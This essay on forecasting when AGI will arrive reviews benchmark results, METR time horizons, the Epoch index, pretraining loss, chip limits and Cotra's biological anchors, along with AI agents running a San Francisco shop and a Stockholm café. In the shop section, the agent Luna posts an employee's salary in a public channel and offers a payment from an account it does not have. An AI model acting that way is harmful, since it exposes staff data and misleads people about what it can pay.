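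*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try and solved every family of prompt variants within four tries. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Nearly three quarters of all wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

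Four tries at each of four prompts makes 16 answers. A model that gets 97% of answers right and makes errors at random would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The real figure was much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. This is better for users than random errors, because they can learn which kinds of question to check. The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, since Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong.

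The exam is therefore good evidence of a flaw, but weak evidence that AI is far from general intelligence. A system that can do a task and only occasionally fails seems to need improvement more than a new kind of design.

### Original insight

In July 2026, Wiblin said that current systems might lack original insight, the kind that makes a person suddenly see a whole problem differently. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. The model worked methodically through possible ways to disprove it and eventually succeeded with a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Wiblin was impressed but did not change his forecast. He saw no flash of insight in the result, and was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics.

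Alberto's *Millennium Pastimes* reports that in September an OpenAI model solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The full problem is one of seven that mathematicians chose in 2000 as a challenge for the new millennium. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel, who points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023.

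These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. A sceptic can still argue that proving a theorem someone else has stated is different from inventing the concepts that make a new theory possible. Patel attributes much of AI's success in mathematics to "incredible persistence", which is not what Wiblin meant by insight.

New theories are also harder to judge than proofs. The introduction to *Terence Tao*, Patel's interview with the mathematician, uses the example of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the solar system. His model was less accurate than Ptolemy's older one because he assumed that orbits were circular. It survived through judgment that nobody has fully explained, and confirmation took decades. If an AI proposed an idea like this today, people might not recognise its value for a long time. Forecasters now give a lot of attention to a more modest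 form of this judgment, "research taste", which is the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes it as the main reason AI research still needs people.

### Progress without the missing ingredients

One of two general replies to all these claims is Alexander's comparison of human brains with rat brains. Evolution seems to have reached human intelligence largely by enlarging a design that already worked. If so, general intelligence may not need a separate component for insight or common sense, and a larger artificial network might acquire these abilities too.

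This reply is suggestive but not decisive. Elephants have larger brains than people, so size alone doesn't explain human intelligence. The comparison also assumes that today's networks already have something equivalent to the basic design of a brain, which LeCun and Sutton dispute. Alexander himself thought people also had an advantage in having bodies that gather useful experience.

The other reply draws on events in late 2025. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher and programmer, called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work properly. Wiblin says many people in the industry then believed that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, gained continual learning, or received some other major design improvement. In December, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer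 and compared the agents to a powerful alien tool.

Tens of thousands of other programmers reacted similarly to Claude Opus 4.5, which they could leave to work alone on substantial projects. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning or world models. More data, computing power and reinforcement learning had made errors rare enough that programmers finally saved time by delegating well-specified tasks.

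This is the best evidence that people are bad at predicting what AI needs. An ability that looks indispensable to a job may turn out to be only the way people do that job. But the agents succeeded at programming, where fast, automatic feedback is plentiful. Their success shows that a system can do without continual learning in one large field of work, not in every field. The remarks by Karpathy that Wiblin quotes are also about programming, not about how soon AGI will arrive.

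### Clean tasks and messy tasks

That qualification leads to what Wiblin considers the strongest case for longer timelines. AI seems to improve faster when feedback during training is denser, but most jobs are messy and provide little feedback. The head of a company, for example, has to decide what deserves attention, deal with strange problems, choose among countless options, and wait months for results.

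Across four tests, AI performance falls as the work gets messier. OpenAI's GDPval consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years of experience. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat the human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

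Those graders were AI models, whereas people had graded the answers in the original paper. Human graders might well be less enthusiastic. Wiblin still thinks the progress is real, because less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human work. His more serious concern is that GDPval tests tasks instead of whole jobs. Other tests of well-specified business work give similarly high scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the best model earned 88.4% of the available credit on 615 questions.

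Vending-Bench 2 simulates a whole job, though a simple one. An AI receives $500 and must make as much money as it can from a vending machine. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The test's creators estimate that a good human player could make over $60,000. Some of the gap comes from oddities of the game, in which the best strategy is to talk suppliers down to almost nothing and sell only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some recent models also earn less because developers have trained them to avoid cutthroat tactics. Still, Wiblin thinks any sensible person would stop to work out how to win, and the models generally do not.

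The AI Village gives groups of models real projects, such as raising money or organising an event. Over one to two years, they raised $2,000 for charity, attracted 23 people to a gathering in a San Francisco park and found 98 subscribers for a newsletter. Earlier models became confused by their own false beliefs about what they were doing. By 2026, models had largely overcome this problem, but they spent too much time planning and too little carrying out the plans.

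AA-Briefcase, a benchmark released in mid-2026, tests models on a month's worth of work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. Models must sort through thousands of disorganised files and satisfy people with conflicting demands. Fable 5, the best model at launch, fully completed only about 3% of the tasks. This all-or-nothing measure understates Fable's performance, because it did many individual parts well, but a client who needs a complete plan may get little value from an incomplete one.

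AI is much better at clean tasks than at messy ones, and nobody knows whether the gap is closing. Earnings on Vending-Bench 2 rose tenfold in a year, but there's no obvious way to compare that with an improvement in mathematics. Wiblin considers whether the gap is closing to be one of the most important questions about when AI will have a large effect on society.

### The shop and the café

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI in realistic conditions, opened a shop in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, in charge of it. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. They want to find out what AI can handle and do not plan to build a chain of shops. One founder, Lukas Petersson, says the failures help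 show how far away full automation is.

Luna orders stock, sets prices, keeps the accounts and schedules the human staff. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the money was left after about five months. The $62,000 loss reported in some accounts, including Huxiu's, was probably the remaining balance. The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs paid for the AI. It charged $48 for one book that normally sells for $25.

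Luna was pleasant to its staff but supervised them poorly. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna approved every last-minute request for leave, which sometimes left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Luna also posted one employee's salary in a public channel and offered another a payment from an account it did not have. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy it had written. Its need for a reminder is a clear example of the weakness in continual learning that Patel described.

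The company's café in Stockholm had similar trouble. Its manager, an AI agent called Mona, arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that an Andon Labs employee blamed the limited context window, because Mona no longer had access to old orders once they dropped out of it.

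Mona, an AI that runs a Stockholm café, first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and spent about $38,000 while earning $9,000, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. Andon Labs then switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which controlled costs more tightly but cut too much. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether because pastries were going to waste in the summer. In November the only food on sale was a wrapped chocolate ball, and lunchtime customers were walking out. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café earned.

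The losses alone prove little, because many cafés run by people fail too, San Francisco rents are very high, and Andon Labs did not give a human manager the same budget and premises for comparison. Petersson says that more ruthless models made higher profits in other tests, so some of the losses may come from training AI to be considerate. The specific mistakes are more informative, because an ordinary manager would not forget last week's order or respond to stale pastries by selling no food. But an AI that can open a café has already done a lot of messy work. Wiblin says that if the businesses ever made a profit and competed successfully with human managers, he would take it as a strong sign that full AGI was close.

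### Why mathematics may be a poor guide

The mathematical proofs and the empty café counter date from the same few months. One explanation for the contrast is feedback. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and the problem doesn't change while a model works on it, so the model can try thousands of approaches, limited only by computing time. A café manager gets one attempt at each day, and regular customers who leave may never explain why.

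Another explanation is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for AI, and the reverse. In an Epoch AI podcast with Barnett from around spring 2025, Ege Erdil points out that raising chess programs from the level of a club player to that of a world champion took about 100,000 times as much computation, counting improvements in software. Human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use. He infers that evolution never optimised people for chess, which left the task relatively easy for machines. By contrast, almost everyone can assemble furniture or adjust a plan when circumstances change. Evolution has probably refined these abilities for a very long time, so they may be much harder to reproduce.

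On this argument, people overrate mathematics as a sign of general intelligence because few of them can prove theorems, which makes it look like the highest form of human thought. Erdil thought common sense and the ability to carry out long plans mattered far more to the economy, and that AI was improving at them much more slowly. He expected AI to take about 30 years to become able to do any job a person could do remotely. Events since then support his ranking of the two kinds of ability better than his date, because agents became useful within months.

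Experience also supports the view that AI succeeds at mathematics before most other work. In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark. When they spoke again in 2026, in *Grant Sanderson*, AI had reached that level without AGI arriving, and Patel conceded that Sanderson had been right.

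### Whether skill at checkable tasks spreads

Almost everyone agrees that current methods will keep making AI systems better at mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. The remaining disagreement is about spillover, or how much training on such tasks improves performance on tasks without checkable answers, and whether it will be enough for a system to run a shop competently.

Patel gives reasons to expect strong spillover from one task to others. Engineers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. Developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use them in many other fields. He thinks researchers can measure signs of general intelligence, such as how fast an AI masters a new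 video game, or whether one that had read only texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel answers, thinks he skips the difficult part, which is turning a vague goal into a score that a model can improve without cheating. She considers this most of the work of building AGI. The café illustrates her point: Mona eliminated food waste, which is easy to measure, but lost the goodwill of customers who came in for lunch, which was harder to measure.

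Patel's examples also differ in kind. The transformer shows that a learning method can work in a new field once engineers train it on data from that field. A skill that carries over without new training would be stronger evidence of spillover, and reasoning models are a better example of such a skill. But developers have trained models on so many subjects that outsiders cannot separate the effect of practice in mathematics from the effect of practice in everything else.

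Wiblin thinks the companies may know more from their own experiments, but he has found nothing they have published. If spillover is weak, AI could become superhuman at programming and stay mediocre at running a small business or overseeing a research programme. If it is strong, more of the training that produced the 2026 proofs might be enough to bring AI to human level at those jobs.

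## Forecasting from capability trends

The second premise of the argument from distance is that AI will take a long time to gain the abilities it lacks. Forecasters can check this by measuring how fast AI has improved and extending the trend. Most tests are little use for this, because models soon get nearly everything right, and scores on the harder tests that replace them aren't comparable with the old ones. A high score also may not mean that a model is useful. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models beat people on a reading comprehension test by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. Forecasters therefore rely mainly on METR's time horizon. They also use an index that combines many tests and a measure of how well models predict text.

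### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They first timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks. The shortest were 66 fragments of software work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. The longest included research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the average time of the people who succeeded, and estimates it if nobody did.

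The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI models and recorded how often each model succeeded. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so they fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results. It has this form:

odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is the length of the task, b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

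Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a time horizon of about 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that it could manage tasks of only about 4 hours at an 80% success rate. These two figures imply that b is about 1, so the odds of success are roughly 16 hours divided by the length of the task. On that curve, Mythos would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes, though METR's estimates are least precise at such extremes.

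When METR plots time horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, which means the horizons are growing exponentially. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. At the start of 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the revised data showed recent growth of about tenfold a year. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is the same rate. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

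The best model's horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. The comparison with 27 hours is rough because the tasks changed, but forecasts based on the older trend were clearly too low.

### From a day's work to a year's

A work month is about 167 hours and a work year about 2,000. We can estimate when AI will complete tasks of either length half the time by counting the doublings from 27 hours to the target and multiplying by the doubling time. A work month is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, or about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6.2).

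| Task length | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 to 10 months (around September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

These dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks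 are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as difficult for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This made some of the early growth easier, but not the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

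### Why neither date is a date for AGI

An AI with a time horizon of one work month would still fail at half of the month-long tasks in METR's collection, which leaves out most kinds of work. Skill at software alone does not satisfy any of the definitions of AGI discussed earlier. Marcus adds that a software engineer's real job may include overseeing projects for months or years, which differs from finishing one long, well-defined task.

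Time horizons are more useful for ruling out AGI than for predicting it. A model that can't finish an hour of programming can't replace most office workers, but one that can finish a month of programming might still be unable to. In 2025, Second Thoughts argued that METR's study was little guide to AGI, except as evidence that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong. The evidence against those forecasts has since weakened. Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, writing in a personal capacity in March 2026. Christiano thought there were no longer strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was not coming soon, and that arrival in one to four years was consistent with existing trends, though he did not say that the trends predicted it.

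### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are mostly well-specified problems in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. AI companies have worked harder on programming than on any other skill, because automatic checks make it easy to train models on and businesses pay well for it. The trend on these tasks, where AI is strongest, therefore probably overstates its progress in other kinds of work.

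The tasks are artificial even as samples of programming. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Software scores every task automatically, so the tasks need less judgment. No task involves coordinating or competing with other AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

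He also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Wiblin is concerned instead that these people see each codebase for the first time. An employee who worked with the same software every day might finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. Businesses compare AI with that employee, and by that standard a 27-hour horizon would be only 2.7 hours. But a tenfold correction is 3.3 doublings, so at the current pace it delays each date in the table by about a year.

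The 50% success rate is another weakness. METR uses it because the data are most precise near the middle of the curve, but few employers would accept a 50% failure rate. On the curve for Mythos, raising the success rate at a given task length from 50% to 99% takes six to seven doublings of the time horizon, or about two years at 3.6 months each. Witkin acknowledges that METR's 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to its 50% horizon, though from a much lower level.

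A model's failures are also unevenly distributed across tasks. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks a model has a 50% chance of completing, it always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. A company can have the model retry the tasks it sometimes completes, provided that someone can tell when it has succeeded. Retrying doesn't help with the tasks it never completes, so the company still needs people for those.

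### Running out of hard tasks

To measure a model's limits accurately, a test needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which amounts to more than a year of progress at the current doubling time.

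Longer tasks are expensive to create. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of designing them. For tasks that take a year, METR would have to wait a year for its human results, by which time the models it wanted to test would be obsolete.

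Marcus replies that METR has run out of hard tasks only at a 50% success rate, and that the existing tasks would still distinguish between models if METR required 80% or 95%. This is a sensible way to keep using the old tasks, but it would measure how reliably AI completes a day's work, not whether it can complete a month's.

### Tests on real work and on judgment

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at tasks their own researchers assign. Naam uses these figures to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading. At an 80% success rate, agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, with the OpenAI figure corrected for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at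 that success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

The gap is smaller at 50%. OpenAI reported that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these four numbers puts the 50% point at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which implies a doubling about every five months. The October figure is roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours, about what one would expect if OpenAI's estimates assume a person who already knows the code. The same curves put the 80% point at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October.

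On OpenAI's real work, agents became able to attempt much longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Four numbers can support only a rough estimate, and researchers probably gave harder work to better agents, which may hide some of the improvement. Still, this is the best available evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of when companies can do without human researchers.

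The judgment tasks that METR added in November partly address the complaint that the tests are artificial. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are nonetheless improving on these tasks too, which is evidence that progress is not confined to checkable problems. But without a doubling time for judgment, nobody can use this trend to forecast a date.

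Despite these weaknesses, the AI Futures Project, whose members forecast the automation of AI research, considers the time horizon the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate programming. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Judging by METR's November figure, both new estimates were still too long.

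### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, covers a wider range of abilities. It combines results from about 40 tests into one score for each model. A statistical method estimates the difficulty of every test and the capability of every model at the same time, so two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link the tests they took.

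According to Wiblin, the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He notes that other analyses of the data show a smaller change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for the same change in four measures of progress and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML, a test that does not let models use external tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work, and there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not be general.

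The index agrees well with METR's trend. Naam reports that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. These rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. The agreement is partly circular, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had already tested.

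A steady rise in the index is also hard to interpret. As with Hendrycks and colleagues' test, equal numbers of points may not be equal gains, and no score on this index corresponds to AGI. The index can show that progress has sped up, but forecasters must judge on other grounds how much more progress AGI requires.

Individual models can also depart from the trend. With Mythos, Anthropic's internal version of the index rose about six months' worth in three months. Its successor two months later seemed to return to the old rate. Wiblin suspected that Mythos was ahead of the trend because Anthropic had trained a much larger model from scratch, rumoured to be five times the size of the previous one. If so, similar jumps should follow whenever a company can afford a new largest model. A forecaster who extrapolated from the months around such a jump would expect AGI much too soon. METR later estimated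 that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which suggests that the faster progress lasted longer than Wiblin first thought.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. If it gave the correct fragment a probability of p, its loss on that fragment is −ln p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and rises steeply as p approaches 0. The model's overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average across the whole text.

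In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. The third column of the table converts each loss into the probability the model typically assigned to the correct fragment.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
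| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

These differences may be important though they look small, because even a weak model can predict the easy fragments of a program. Later gains have to come from the difficult fragments, where predicting what comes next may require understanding what the program does.

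Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. OpenAI expects new abilities at 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says nobody could have predicted which abilities appeared at earlier levels. A forecaster can therefore predict the loss without being able to predict when AGI will arrive.

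Loss also doesn't capture a large part of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. AI improved enormously in that time, mainly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also published Anthropic's own curve, which shows loss falling over time as well.

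People disagree about why OpenAI's loss began to fall so fast. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in computing power and a smaller part to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and the fall should slow when the backlog runs out. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI used only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If nobody corrected for that, the change could hide some of the earlier progress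 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026.

All these explanations are compatible with rapid progress in 2026. They differ on whether it will continue, and results from a few more models should help to decide between them. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text, divided in the same way, which allows a useful comparison. The result was 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

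### Whether companies bought the gains with more computation

A model often does better if it can reason for longer before it answers, which is known as inference scaling. This adds to the cost of every use, whereas a company pays only once to train a better model. In January 2026, Wiblin suggested that more than half of the previous year's gains might have come from inference scaling. If each doubling of the time horizon required much more computation per answer, AI would eventually cost more than the people it was meant to replace, and the trend would lose its economic importance.

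A reader of *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested testing this objection by comparing how fast costs and time horizons double. If costs double faster, AI is becoming more expensive relative to human labour. Redwood Research examined METR's tasks and found no such increase. Wiblin reports that as models took on longer tasks, their cost stayed near 3% of what a person would cost. At that rate, if a person charged $1,600 for two days' work, the AI would cost about $48.

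Models now write hundreds or thousands of times as much reasoning as they did several years ago, but mainly because people give them larger tasks, which also take people longer. The price per token has fallen too. Wiblin has largely withdrawn his objection, though he notes that Redwood's result is one analysis of one set of tasks. He adds that at 3% of the cost of a person, an AI could think about 30 times as long before it cost as much. This would be a one-time gain, and it might be modest, since extra thinking eventually stops helping.

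Total spending on AI has nevertheless risen steeply. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at public prices, up from $1,500 in September. This is consistent with Redwood's finding, because the researchers were using agents for much more work, and total spending can rise while the cost of each task stays the same.

### What could end the trends

No exponential trend continues forever, and these may depend on causes that are already running out. One may be the growth of reinforcement learning, which long used only a small share of training compute. Companies could increase that share very quickly while it was small, but not after it became a large part of the total. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that this increase explains the recent acceleration, and that it would permanently bring the older trend forward by less than a year.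 *METR Time Horizons* likewise predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, and the drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss has added a second source of progress.

Wiblin notes that people have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that AI was about to hit a wall. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that progress is about to stop, but it doesn't show that growth can continue at any particular rate. The one clear break in METR's trend so far was an acceleration, so sceptics should be as cautious about projecting the earlier seven-month doubling time as enthusiasts should be about projecting the current, faster pace.

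Chip supply is a more definite limit. The world's computing power for AI has been tripling every year, but the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI companies have made up the difference by using better chips and by taking over production that would otherwise go to phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. Suppose AI uses a fifth of all advanced chips, and the number it uses doubles every year while total production grows by 20%. AI would need every advanced chip produced in a little over three years. After that, the number of AI chips could grow no faster than total production.

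Signs of scarcity are already visible. Renting an Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, cost 50% more in July 2026 than in December 2025, although old chips normally become cheaper. Wiblin expects AI to use a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030. Companies could then no longer increase training computation as fast as they do now, and he expects progress to slow unless they find another source of improvement.

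Three of the four dates in the extrapolation table fall before 2030. The exception is the date for a work year at the older pace, which a chip shortage could push well past mid-2030. So if AGI depends mainly on these trends continuing, it is more likely to arrive in any given year before about 2030 than in any given year soon after. A forecaster who accepts this should assign substantial probability to the next few years and spread much of the rest over a long tail. Progress would slow rather than stop, because better chip designs and more efficient training methods would still bring gains, and AI may help find them.

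## Forecasting from computing power and base rates

Long before METR measured time horizons, forecasters estimated in other ways when AGI would arrive. Some estimated how much computation AGI would require and when a developer could afford it. Others ignored the technology and used base rates, meaning how often comparable efforts have succeeded. Neither method relies on benchmark scores, but each depends on at least one number that nobody can measure.

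### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast based on computing power. Her target was "transformative AI", a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary of her draft report, she asked when a developer could afford to train such a model. She measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

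Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. But it is unclear what should count as "training" a brain, so Cotra gave six answers, which she called biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

The lowest anchor is based on the computation one person's brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra set it well above the raw biological figure, partly because human-made things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The highest anchor is based on all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. To estimate this, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

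Three anchors describe an artificial network that computes as much per second as a brain. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped or hurt. Training requires fairly little computation if a few seconds are enough, but each lesson requires far more if it takes years, as it might for a business strategy. The last anchor also assumes slow feedback, but its model has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

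| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these suggests | – | 10% |

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that its price would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Forecasters use "effective compute" to mean computation adjusted for such improvements.

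Combining these projections with the anchors gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, which she said was mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than events.

### Yudkowsky's objection

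Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as an imaginary conversation with earlier forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec had by then moved his forecast to 2040.

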